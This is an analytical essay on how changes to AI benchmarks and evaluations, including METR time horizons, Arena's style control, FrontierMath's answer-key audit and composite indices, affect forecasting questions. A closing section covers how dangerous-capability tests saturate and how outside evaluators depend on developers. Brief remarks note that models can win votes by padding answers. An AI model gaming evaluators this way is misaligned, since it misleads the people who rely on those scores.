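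The correction lowered Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon from 14 hours and 30 minutes in February to 11 hours and 59 minutes. A question asking whether any model would reach 12 hours would have resolved "Yes" at the end of February but "No" a week later, when the estimate was one minute short. GPT-5 is a weaker model and its estimate probably fell less, but a full 20% drop would have lowered it from 214 minutes to 171 and changed the answer to the three-hour question back to "No".

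Later that month METR published an analysis of how much other reasonable choices would matter, mostly using Opus 4.6 as the example. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails tasks that should be very easy, while the logistic curve predicts that it will almost never do so. Those failures flatten the whole fitted curve, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. When METR counted Opus 4.6 as passing every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this change improved its results.

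The choice of tasks had a larger effect. About 15% of the suite is public, and leaving those tasks out cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours and 11 minutes. For most models the difference was 5 to 10%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the ones responsible for its drop. Almost all of that drop came from a few long machine-learning problems on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. METR thinks this shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate, which seems right given that so few tasks in the suite are long.

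Human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual professionals' times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. Many of the longest tasks on the list are probably shorter than listed, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise, observing the effect and extrapolating back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's time horizon by 36%, to 7 hours and 38 minutes, though METR couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

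### A ceiling at 16 hours

METR's *February 2026 progress report* notes that the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. TH1.1 has more long tasks, but none over 30 hours. When a model succeeds on most tasks in the suite, few failures remain to show where its success rate falls as tasks get longer, so the fitted horizon depends increasingly on the assumed shape of the curve. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite". The page had no new results by August and listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a horizon.

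The notice affected a forecast that Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, made on 14 January. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting that the best 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. Cotra started from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours. If the best horizon doubled every 196 days, as it had over the long run, it would reach about 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to 24 because recent progress might have been faster.

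The January revision alone would have changed that calculation. Extrapolating from TH1.1's figure for Opus 4.5, using TH1.1's post-2023 doubling time, gives a horizon of about 44 hours by the end of the year, which is above Cotra's 80th percentile. The same calculation with TH1's figures gives about 26 hours.

The ceiling is a bigger problem for scoring the forecast. If Cotra's percentiles follow a smooth curve on a log scale, about three quarters of the probability was on outcomes above 16 hours. A high reading from TH1.1 would be good evidence that the horizon had passed the low end of the forecast, but it could not reliably separate outcomes within that range, such as 20 hours and 40. A question about METR's published number might still resolve normally, since METR can publish a figure and call it unreliable, but that figure would be poor evidence for a question about what AI can do.

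By 5 March, Cotra considered the January forecast much too low. Opus 4.6 had at least sometimes solved 14 of the suite's 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and the 95% interval for its horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, "if we could measure this", but doubted that METR could build enough suitable tasks in time.

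Cotra also questioned whether the measure makes sense at that length. An hour of debugging is almost impossible to split among several people because each step depends on the last, but a project that takes one person a month usually divides into parts that several people can do at once. If most very long tasks are collections of shorter ones, an agent that can reliably do two-week tasks might be able to make progress on projects of any size, and a horizon measured in months would mean little. Cotra expects splitting projects this way probably won't fully work, since a person who understands the whole project still has an advantage. A colleague at METR proposed measuring the calendar time a large team would need instead, which would change the quantity again.

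Without reliable measurements for the most capable models, others began to estimate their horizons. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines many benchmarks into one score, which can be converted into the horizon METR might have found. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives a reconstructed figure of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September, already above Cotra's January median. Naam disputes this figure because it is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate of the tasks its models can handle in real work inside the company. When Naam compares the same models on both measures, at 80% success, the ratio is 33, so much of the larger gap comes from comparing different models. A ratio of 33 is still large, but part of it is to be expected because METR's tasks, unlike most office work, have clear instructions and automatic checks. A reconstructed horizon is also only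 a prediction of what METR would have measured, so there is no obvious reason to use it to resolve a question that names METR's figure.

### The November 2026 update

METR released an updated chart and new evaluations on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) covers public models' abilities relevant to speeding up AI research, and its full title adds that these "are getting harder to measure". METR added tasks that should take people far longer than the earlier ones, and more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgment than on coding.

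In one of the new exercises, models designed AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers found none of them useful, although they rated the newest models "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In another exercise, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks of this kind to remain hard to establish.

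Longer tasks can raise the ceiling, but a question written about TH1.1 would still be hard to resolve with figures from the new tasks. If the new tasks give a horizon of 60 hours, some of the difference from an earlier figure will come from progress and some from the new mix of tasks, as happened in January. Adding open-ended tasks, where models are weaker, could lower a model's figure. The only direct way to separate progress from the change of tasks is to run the same models on both sets, which gets harder as companies retire old models.

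Newsroom America reports that METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months, but the chart METR published in March 2025 showed a doubling time of around seven months. The four-month figure is close to TH1.1's post-2023 doubling time of 131 days.

It is also unsafe to predict scores on longer tasks from the old curve. Nguyen and Fithian point out that difficulty might rise unusually slowly or quickly with task length beyond a day of human time, just as it rises unusually slowly between 2 and 30 minutes, and that a straight-line model would not reveal this. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, tested a related assumption, that the first steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one. Zhao asked two open models for either a certain number of steps or twice as many, and compared accuracy on the steps that both versions shared. Accuracy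 was lower in the longer version in all four experiments. Much of the effect seems to have come from the longer lists in the prompt rather than from the extra steps. The experiments used an artificial task, so they don't show how large the effect would be in METR's suite, but they are a reason to doubt that a model's results on eight-hour tasks predict how it would do in the first eight hours of a 40-hour task.

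### How far to trust the doubling time

One of the main METR researchers behind the measure wrote in January that the slope of the trend matters more than any model's exact horizon, and admitted to having "no idea" whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong on 29 November, supports that view. It carried the uncertainty in human task times through to the final results, including the attempts in which people failed. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

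An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope, but it moves the date on which the horizon passes any given level. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at 131 days per doubling, such an error would move that date by about five months.

ErnestScribbler examined uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, using a fixed set of tasks. When METR changed the tasks in January, the post-2023 doubling time fell by 21%, more than in any of ErnestScribbler's variations. The doubling time is therefore considerably more reliable for forecasts within one version of the suite than across versions.

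Errors that grow with task length are more serious because they change the slope of the trend. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger professionals, who would have finished them faster, and METR's public data can't rule this out. The METR author who defends the slope argues that even errors of this kind would have little effect on the long-run doubling time, since the tasks range from seconds to many hours. But he or she also relays a colleague's objection that most of the longest tasks have only estimated times, so a consistent mistake in those estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. Between GPT-4's 0314 version and Claude Opus 4.5, the TH1.1 horizon rose from 3.5 to 320 minutes, or about 6.5 doublings. If the estimates for long tasks were twice as high as they should be and Opus 4.5's horizon were really 160 minutes, there would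 have been 5.5 doublings, and the doubling time between the two models would be 18% longer.

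## Changes to benchmark contents, ranking rules, indices and surveys

METR compared its old and new figures at length. Arena, which ranks models by visitors' votes, changes its methods about once a month, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* often covers a change in a few lines. Changes to how Arena calculates its scores can decide which model comes first. Arena has also changed its name, from Chatbot Arena to LMArena and then, early in 2026, to Arena, when it moved to a new web address. Polymarket still gave the old address in a contract that June, which does little harm while that address works.

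### How votes become scores

Arena shows visitors which models wrote the two answers only after they vote, and Contrary Research, which publishes reports on technology companies, notes that it ignores any vote cast after that. Arena then fits a Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical method for turning paired contests into a ranking. Each AI model gets a strength, β, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

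P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

Two equally strong models each win half the votes. If one model is stronger by 0.5, it wins about 62% of the votes. Arena picks the strengths that make the recorded votes as likely as possible and rescales them into scores. On the usual Elo scale, a difference of 0.1 in strength is about 17 points.

### Style control

In August 2024, the research group that then ran Arena was trying to explain why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low when many users had the opposite impression. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) tests whether voters were rewarding long, heavily formatted answers. LMSYS added a term to the formula for the difference in style between the two answers:

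P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γz))

Here z measures how much longer or more formatted A's answer is, and γ measures how strongly voters respond to that. There are four such terms, for length, headers, bold text and lists. LMSYS measures length in tokens, the word fragments that models process, and divides the difference between the two answers' lengths by their sum. A 20-token gap therefore gives 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20. LMSYS then normalises these values to make the four terms comparable.

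Length had by far the largest effect, with a γ of 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. Between two equally strong models, an answer that is one normalised unit longer should win about 56% of the votes, equivalent to a 43-point Elo lead. If a model leads by 10 points and its answers are typically half a unit longer than its rival's, style control would subtract about 22 points for length and put the model roughly 12 points behind.

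These are some of the ranks LMSYS found with style control off and on:

| Model | All prompts, off | All prompts, on | Hard prompts, off | Hard prompts, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Grok-2 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |

With style control on, ChatGPT-4o stayed first in the ranking for all prompts, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to joint first in the ranking for hard prompts. A question about whether Anthropic had a top-ranked model on hard prompts would therefore have resolved "No" with style control off and "Yes" with it on, based on the same votes. Controlling for formatting alone moved Claude up, but controlling for length alone left it second, even though length matters more on average.

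LMSYS argues for style control because people who consult a ranking usually want to know which model gives correct and useful answers, and a model can gain votes by padding its answers. LMSYS also acknowledges that length and quality can have a common cause. A model that explains its reasoning step by step writes more and may also be right more often, in which case style control would take away credit it had earned. It's impossible to tell from votes alone how often this happens, and LMSYS hoped to run randomised trials to find out.

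A contract that specifies "style control on" for a date two years away also leaves open which features Arena will control for by then. LMSYS said it would keep changing the method, and LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* tests a later version that also controls for emojis and for how positive or negative an answer sounds.

Style control began as an option and had become the default by 26 August 2025, when Arena made an exception for its search leaderboard because style affected those votes differently. The changelog starts in mid-July 2025 and has no entry for the switch, so the switch probably happened before then. *Chatbot Arena*, from the third-party tracker LLM Reference, still listed style control as the default view on 28 October 2026. The switch would have changed the scores in the default table even with no new votes.

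### How Polymarket specified the setting

Polymarket runs separate contracts for style control on and off, and puts the setting in the title. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?*, a listing of one of the "on" contracts, shows $2.4 million of trading on which company would lead at noon on 31 December 2025. Google won. The rules called for the table "set to default (style control on)", which was clear because style control was on by default. If Arena had changed its default in December, "default" and "style control on" would have meant different tables, and traders would have had to guess which one counted.

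Polymarket also had to choose which Arena column would decide its contracts. The "Score" column gives each model a number, while the "Rank" column accounts for uncertainty, so models with overlapping confidence intervals can share a rank. Accrue's *Best AI model on April 17?* shows a 2026 contract, with style control off, that paid out on the highest score and broke ties alphabetically. Polymarket Explorer's *Best AI model on June 20?* shows that by June a similar contract used rank first, then score, including any unrounded digits in the underlying data, and then alphabetical order.

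The change should affect the winner only if the top models show the same rounded score. The model with the highest score can't be clearly worse than any other, so it should always share first rank, and the score then breaks the tie. If the top rounded scores had matched, the April contract could have been decided by alphabetical order. Accrue's listing had "claude-opus-4-6-thinking" at 95% and plain "claude-opus-4-6" at less than 1%. If those two had tied, the plain version would have won because its shorter name comes first alphabetically. Under the June rule, a difference of a hundredth of a point would have determined the winner.

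A question about rank alone is more exposed to changes in method. In July 2025, Arena began giving more weight to contests between models that appeared less often, so that heavily tested models would not dominate the fit. This widened the confidence intervals, and Arena warned that there would be more ties. A question such as "Will this model be ranked first?" became more likely to resolve "Yes", because a model that is hard to distinguish from the leader can share first rank.

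Official copies of a table can also disagree. In andreferretti's *Text style control is out of sync*, a user points out that Gemini Flash 3.5 was in the top 10 on Arena's website but missing from Arena's downloadable dataset of style-controlled scores. Arena's staff added it by hand. An automated resolver would probably have used the dataset, because it is easier to read than the page, and so missed the model.

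### Changing who answers a survey

Arena is in effect a survey of whoever visits, so its results also depend on who votes and what they ask. Its video rankings first used Discord, a chat service, where people could also vote on videos made from other people's prompts. After Arena moved this voting to its own website, only the person who wrote the prompt could vote. In March 2026 Arena merged all the votes into one ranking and dropped the separate category for votes by prompt authors, the only part of the old data collected in the same way as the new.

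Arena made a larger change on 12 May 2026. Since March, it had been turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into contests between two models, and it now began counting those votes. They came from longer conversations, with harder prompts and more coding. If model A wins 52% of the ordinary votes against model B but only 45% of the new votes, B moves ahead once the new votes make up more than 29% of the total, even though neither the models nor the voters' preferences have changed.

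Arena's reason was that more votes make scores more precise and let ranks settle sooner. It also found that voters in these contests favoured the answer on the left, and favoured a model from the same company as the model they had just been talking to. It corrected for both new biases with extra terms, much as it does for style, which seems sensible. But Arena also planned to add the votes from March to May over the following month, so someone who looked up an April result in June might have found a different score from the one shown in April. In July it instead dropped earlier votes for Claude Fable 5, recalculating the model's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards. For a question that closed in June, a snapshot from June would be the only reliable record.

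Changing the wording of an official survey causes the same problem. Imagine a survey of 1,000 firms, of which 120 use AI to make their products and another 60 use it only for office work such as writing emails. Measured adoption is 12% if the question covers only AI used in production, and 18% if it covers AI used in any part of the business. The broader question may be better, since most people would say that all 180 firms use AI, but switching to it would turn a forecast of 15% from too high to too low even if no firm changed how it used AI. The agency could measure the effect of the wording by asking a random half of the firms the old question and the rest the new one for a few rounds.

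### Fixing a score that rewards the wrong thing

Sometimes the maintainer has little choice but to change a measure. Arena also ranks AI agents using records of how they behave in real tasks. One measure, Steerability, originally counted how often an agent fixed a mistake right after the user corrected it, so agents got no credit for making few mistakes.

Arena's old formula measured the share of an agent's mistakes that it fixed when corrected. An agent that made 20 mistakes in 200 turns and fixed 16 would score 80%, while one that made four mistakes in 200 turns and fixed two would score 50%, though most users would much rather have the second. If the formula instead measured the share of turns that were right the first time, the scores would be 90% and 98%. The new formula, introduced on 30 September 2026, is more complicated because it penalises repeated corrections more heavily, but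 it counts every turn that can be judged. The old formula would have penalised the best agents more and more as they improved.

Twelve days later, Arena made a similar change to Bash Recovery, a measure of how agents cope with errors when typing commands to a computer. It replaced a set of simple rules for spotting errors with an AI judge, started counting errors per command, and reported that many models' positions had shifted. It also renamed the measure Bash Reliability, so anyone resolving a question about "Bash Recovery" will notice that it is gone. Steerability kept its name, so a resolver could easily mistake a score under the new formula for one under the old. Arena promised to publish past scores for both measures, recalculated with the new method.

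### The FrontierMath correction

Correcting a test's answers is harder to object to than changing a formula, but it can affect scores far more. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI. Its hardest part, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems written mostly by professors and postdoctoral researchers. For each problem, a model submits a short program that returns its answer, and Epoch AI's software compares it with a stored answer. If the stored answer is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly gets no credit.

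Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records the smaller changes that came first. In November 2025, Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens because they were increasingly running out, and reran a selection of recent strong models. In January 2026, it found faults affecting two Tier 4 problems. One was in the grader, so Epoch AI could regrade existing answers. The other was in the problem itself, so it reran every model that had scored over 10%. GPT-5.2 Pro got both problems right. The tier has 48 private problems, so two are worth 4.2 percentage points, which could decide a forecasting question weeks after it closed if the score was near the threshold.

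The full audit followed in the spring. According to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet also known as QbitAI, OpenAI had found more errors than expected while testing its models. Epoch AI used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to look for suspicious problems, then had mathematicians check them. A notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page, dated 11 May, put the share with fatal errors at about a third. When version 2 came out on 12 June, the share was 42%, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the breakdown:

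| | Problems in version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Problems in version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose for all models on the corrected version of FrontierMath, though the order of the models stayed similar. Claude Fable 5 led Tier 4 with 88%. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* had reported 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro on the old version. The 50-point gap combines the effects of a newer model and a corrected test, so it should not be read as progress.

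By a rough estimate, the correction alone would probably raise GPT-5.4 Pro's score from 38% to somewhere between 44% and 73%. A score of 38% is 18 of the 48 private problems. Version 2 has 41 private problems, since two of its 43 are public. If all 18 correct answers still counted, removing seven problems alone would lift the score to 44%. If the model had also been right on all 12 corrected problems and the old answer key had marked it wrong each time, it would have 30 out of 41, or 73%. Finding the true effect would require the same model's results on both versions.

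Epoch AI produced such results for some models. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch AI's announcements, quotes it as saying it added version 2 scores for "a selection of notable models", including recent versions of Claude Opus. The old results are still online, on a page with "old" in its title. Forecasters can't reasonably ask for much more, since a question about version 1 still has a source and anyone who wants to continue the series has some models to link the two versions.

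The correction may also be biased. A model is most likely to flag a problem when its own answer disagrees with the stored one, so an audit that starts with models will tend to find errors that lowered the models' scores more often than errors that raised them, such as a stored answer that matches a common mistake. This may partly explain why no scores fell. The mathematicians' review should have prevented false corrections, but it could not catch errors in unflagged problems.

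OpenAI had a conflict of interest because it funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of its problems and solutions. The first model to top the corrected tables was Anthropic's, which lessens the concern that the funder could complain about errors and then come out ahead.

There is a strong argument for correcting faulty benchmark questions. In a Stanford (2025) article, researchers warn that they can push weaker models up a ranking and penalise better ones, and that developers then put money into the wrong models. On FrontierMath the order hardly changed, so the errors mainly affected the scores themselves. This matters more to someone who has forecast when AI will reach 80% than to someone choosing a model. As on SWE-bench Verified, faulty problems limited the score a model could honestly reach. If no model could be marked correct on any of the 19 faulty problems in Tier 4,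 the maximum on the old version was 31 out of 50, or 62%.

Forecasters had a month's warning of this correction and could have raised their forecasts on 11 May, when it became clear that many correct answers had probably been marked wrong. More such warnings may follow. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI launched Benchmark Reviews in October, which audits other organisations' benchmarks and labels them as verified, flawed or lacking enough information. When a question's resolution source is labelled "flawed", forecasters have good reason to expect that the maintainer will revise the benchmark or that developers will stop using it.

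### What it means to have solved Tier 4

When Epoch AI introduced Tier 4 in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, and Epoch suggested that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. In September 2026, Epoch declared the tier saturated. OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, also called it saturated and reported a score of 98% (97.6% before rounding), which matches 40 of the 41 private problems.

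Epoch AI's reason was different. 量子位 explains that Epoch AI counted a problem as solved if any model had ever solved it, in any attempt. Only one problem was still unsolved before Astra. Astra solved it, so every problem had been solved at least once, though no model had solved them all in one run. The problem's author, the mathematician Jay Pantone, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own.

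A question that asked whether AI would "solve all of FrontierMath Tier 4" by the end of September would thus have had two defensible answers. The cumulative count, which includes every problem that any model has solved, also reaches 100% more easily than a single model's score. If ten models each independently solved a random 80% of 41 problems, the chance that all ten missed a particular problem would be 0.2 to the power of ten, or about one in ten million. Together they would almost certainly solve every problem, although each would fail on about eight. Real models tend to fail on the same problems, which is why the last problem wasn't solved until September, but the two measures can still differ widely.

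The name "FrontierMath" now covers more than the four tiers. Epoch AI has added a set of unsolved research problems and a second set, FrontierMath Erdős, in which a model must write a complete, computer-checkable proof of an open problem. Astra solved two of the 68 Erdős problems (3%) in September. A forecasting question that specifies only a model's "FrontierMath score" could now resolve at 98% or 3%, depending on the problem set.

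A model can get two different scores on a benchmark even when the tasks are fixed. The news site EconoTimes (2026) reports that the ARC Prize Foundation recorded two results for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of abstract puzzles. The model got 62.7% with the foundation's standard software for connecting a model to the puzzles and 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter". OpenAI announced the higher figure and called the benchmark saturated. The lower score measures how well the model does under the same conditions as its rivals, and the higher one measures how well it can do with software that suits it. A forecasting question with a threshold of 90% has to specify which score counts.

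Failed runs raise a similar problem on a smaller scale. When Epoch AI tested Grok 4 on the original Tier 4, connection errors affected eight of the 48 problems, and Epoch generally marked those as wrong. Grok 4's published score was 2%, or one problem. If it had solved all eight as well, it would have scored 19%. That is very unlikely for a model that solved only one of the other 40, but for a stronger model, the way failed runs are scored could easily decide how a forecasting question resolves.

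### Composite indices

A composite index combines the results of many tests into one number, so a change to any of those tests can affect it. Its publisher also decides which tests to include and how much each counts, so two reasonable publishers can disagree about who leads.

In September 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis scored GPT-6 Astra at 61 on its Intelligence Index, level with the older GPT-5.6 Sol and five points below Claude Fable 5.1 (*Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The Epoch Capabilities Index ranked Astra first, with 166 to Fable 5.1's 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol's 162 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). The two indices use different scales, so only their rankings can be compared.

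Lee's breakdown shows that the ranking depends on the mix of tests. OpenAI's Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 to 167 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. If a new index averaged Epoch AI's overall score with its software score and gave software a weight of 40%, both models would get 165.2. With any more weight on software, Fable 5.1 would lead, even though neither model had changed.

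Publishers have good reason to replace saturated tests, which add nearly the same amount to every leading model's index, but doing so can change the level of the index substantially. Suppose an index is the plain average of ten tests, and a model scores 95% on two of them and an average of 60% on the other eight. Its index is 67. If the publisher replaces the two easy tests with hard ones on which the model scores 20%, the index falls to 52. A question about whether any model will reach 70 before the end of the year, which had looked nearly settled, then becomes uncertain again.

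Keeping the old tests would avoid the break, but the index would gradually stop measuring anything of interest. With two of its ten tests near their maximum scores, a 10-point improvement on each of the other eight raises the index by only eight points. As more tests approach their maximum, the index rises more slowly even if the models are improving as fast as before, and a forecaster who extrapolated it would conclude that AI progress was levelling off.

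## Safety evaluations that lose a model, a grader or a usable scale

When a safety test stops working, the developer still has to decide whether to release its model. A test can stop working even if its tasks never change, because it also depends on older models for comparison, a grader, and online services that someone else runs.

### Older models that nobody can rerun

Developers usually compare a new model's safety score with the scores of earlier models. Suppose an older model gave harmful answers to 8% of a test's prompts and a new one does so for 5%. If the maintainer has removed some faulty prompts in the meantime, the drop may come from the change to the test. Checking this requires running the older model on the new version of the test. If the older model now gives harmful answers to 4% of the prompts, the new model is the more harmful one on this test.

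Often nobody outside the developer can rerun a retired model. Most leading models run only on computers their developers control, and customers reach them through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. When the developer retires a model, those requests fail, and customers have no copy to run. If the testers saved the old model's answers, a new grader can still score them, but the model can't answer new prompts. Partly for this reason, METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models when it revised its time-horizon tasks. Models with downloadable weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, avoid the problem as long as someone keeps a copy.

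The Epoch Capabilities Index offers a partial way around it. The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing in which the chance of success depends on the gap between a model's ability, C, and a benchmark's difficulty, D. In its simplest form:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(C − D))

Suppose a retired model scored 50% on benchmark A, and a current model scores 73% on A and 50% on a newer benchmark, B. On a logistic scale, the current model is one unit more able than the retired one, and B is one unit harder than A, so the retired model would probably have scored about 27% on B. This estimate depends on A because it is the only benchmark both models took. If the current model saw some of A's answers in training and would otherwise have scored 62%, the true gap between the models is only about half a unit.

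Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, keeps its own version of the index. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Scores on this version and the public index aren't directly comparable because too few results link the two.

Changes to online services can also disrupt evaluations. If a test asks an AI agent to buy something on a real website and the shop redesigns its checkout page, the agent may fail for reasons unrelated to its ability, and the testers can't restore the old page. Outside testers also depend on the developer for access to the model. METR (2026) had ten business days of API access, with the model's reasoning visible, for its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1. A tester who found a faulty task after such access ended would probably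 need the company's permission to repeat the run.

### A grader with a closing date

Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores how toxic a piece of text is. Jigsaw built it to help websites moderate comments. By 2023 Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had also used it to evaluate their models' output and reduce harmful training data, according to Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023). *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) documents how heavily several research fields, including LLM evaluation, came to depend on this proprietary tool as the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement.

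The service closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw says in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that it will not directly help users move to another tool. It also stopped taking requests for higher usage limits in February, so anyone who wants to rescore a large collection has to do it within an existing limit. At one text per second, rescoring about 2.2 million texts would take the last 26 days of the year.

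Perspective's scores changed even while it was running, because Jigsaw retrained the underlying models from time to time. In 2023 Pozzobon and colleagues used the then-current version to rescore the models on HELM, a widely used public benchmark, and got a different ranking.

A small shift in the grader can change the measured toxicity of the same answers. Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 answers score at least 0.5 and so count as toxic, and 40 of those score between 0.50 and 0.55. If a retrained grader lowers every score by 0.05, the toxic share falls from 10% to about 6%. A researcher who compared a new model's result from the current grader with the 10% in an older paper could mistake the grader's shift for an improvement in safety.

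After the closure, anyone with the saved texts and scores can still check a study's arithmetic, but nobody can score a new model in the same way. To continue a series, researchers can score the same texts with Perspective and its replacement while both still run. That comparison covers only texts like the ones they scored, and a new model may write differently.

Many safety tests now use a language model as the grader, and its developer can change or retire it. The grading rules can also change while the grader stays the same, as xAI's did for MASK. Without scores for older models under the new rules, outsiders can't tell how much less Grok really lies.

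### When a test can no longer rule anything out

Developers mostly use capability tests to rule danger out. If a model fails tasks that any dangerous system could do, it is below the threshold. A model that passes every task may or may not be dangerous, because real research is harder than a set of short, well-defined tasks. The developer then has to look for other evidence.

This happened to Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In an earlier system card, Anthropic described its tests of research ability as close to saturation. It also reported employees' estimates of how much the model sped up their work. The median was two times and the mean more than three, so a few people must have given much higher figures.

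Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used another staff survey as evidence that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and found this evidence inadequate because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative. In a survey of 20 people, one answer is 5% of the total. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report also relied on internal test suites and monitoring that Anthropic did not publish. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, and agreed that the risk was very low only because of evidence that came out later, including its own tests.

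Claude Mythos Preview followed two months after Opus 4.6. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, it completed two of three AI research tasks that would take a person more than 40 hours. Three tasks allow only four possible scores, and one more success would have reached the top of the scale. Anthropic again surveyed its staff, who reported a productivity gain of about fourfold. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research asks for basic details, such as what the question was and how long people spent answering it. Redwood also suggests leaving such surveys out of future cards if Anthropic doesn't think they reveal much.

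METR's tests also reached their limit. In May, METR warned that its time horizons were unreliable above 16 hours. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper bound on the model's abilities. Based partly on past trends and a little information from Anthropic, it still judged Mythos 5 unlikely to be able to fully automate research projects lasting several weeks.

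For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR was by then relying mainly on information from Anthropic. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, while METR ran only a few tests of its own. Anthropic could also edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

### Measuring the pace of progress instead

Anthropic's current policy, in force since July 2026, doesn't depend on any one test. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the policy's research threshold. One is a model that could do the work of all the company's research scientists and engineers for a similar price. The other is a doubling in the pace of improvement, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would at the baseline rate. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely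 to lead to even greater acceleration.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside attempt to measure how fast Anthropic is improving its models. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

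Part of the evidence is Anthropic's internal index. METR measured acceleration by comparing how fast scores rose before and after October 2025, and found a ratio of about 1.9. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. Even if 1.5 to 2.8 is a 95% interval and nothing else is uncertain, the chance that the true ratio was at least 2 is only about 40%.

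The ratio also depends on the baseline. Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which may make the later increase look larger. The policy also requires a comparison with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much to research. If that progress was 20% faster than METR's baseline, a ratio of 1.9 becomes 1.6.

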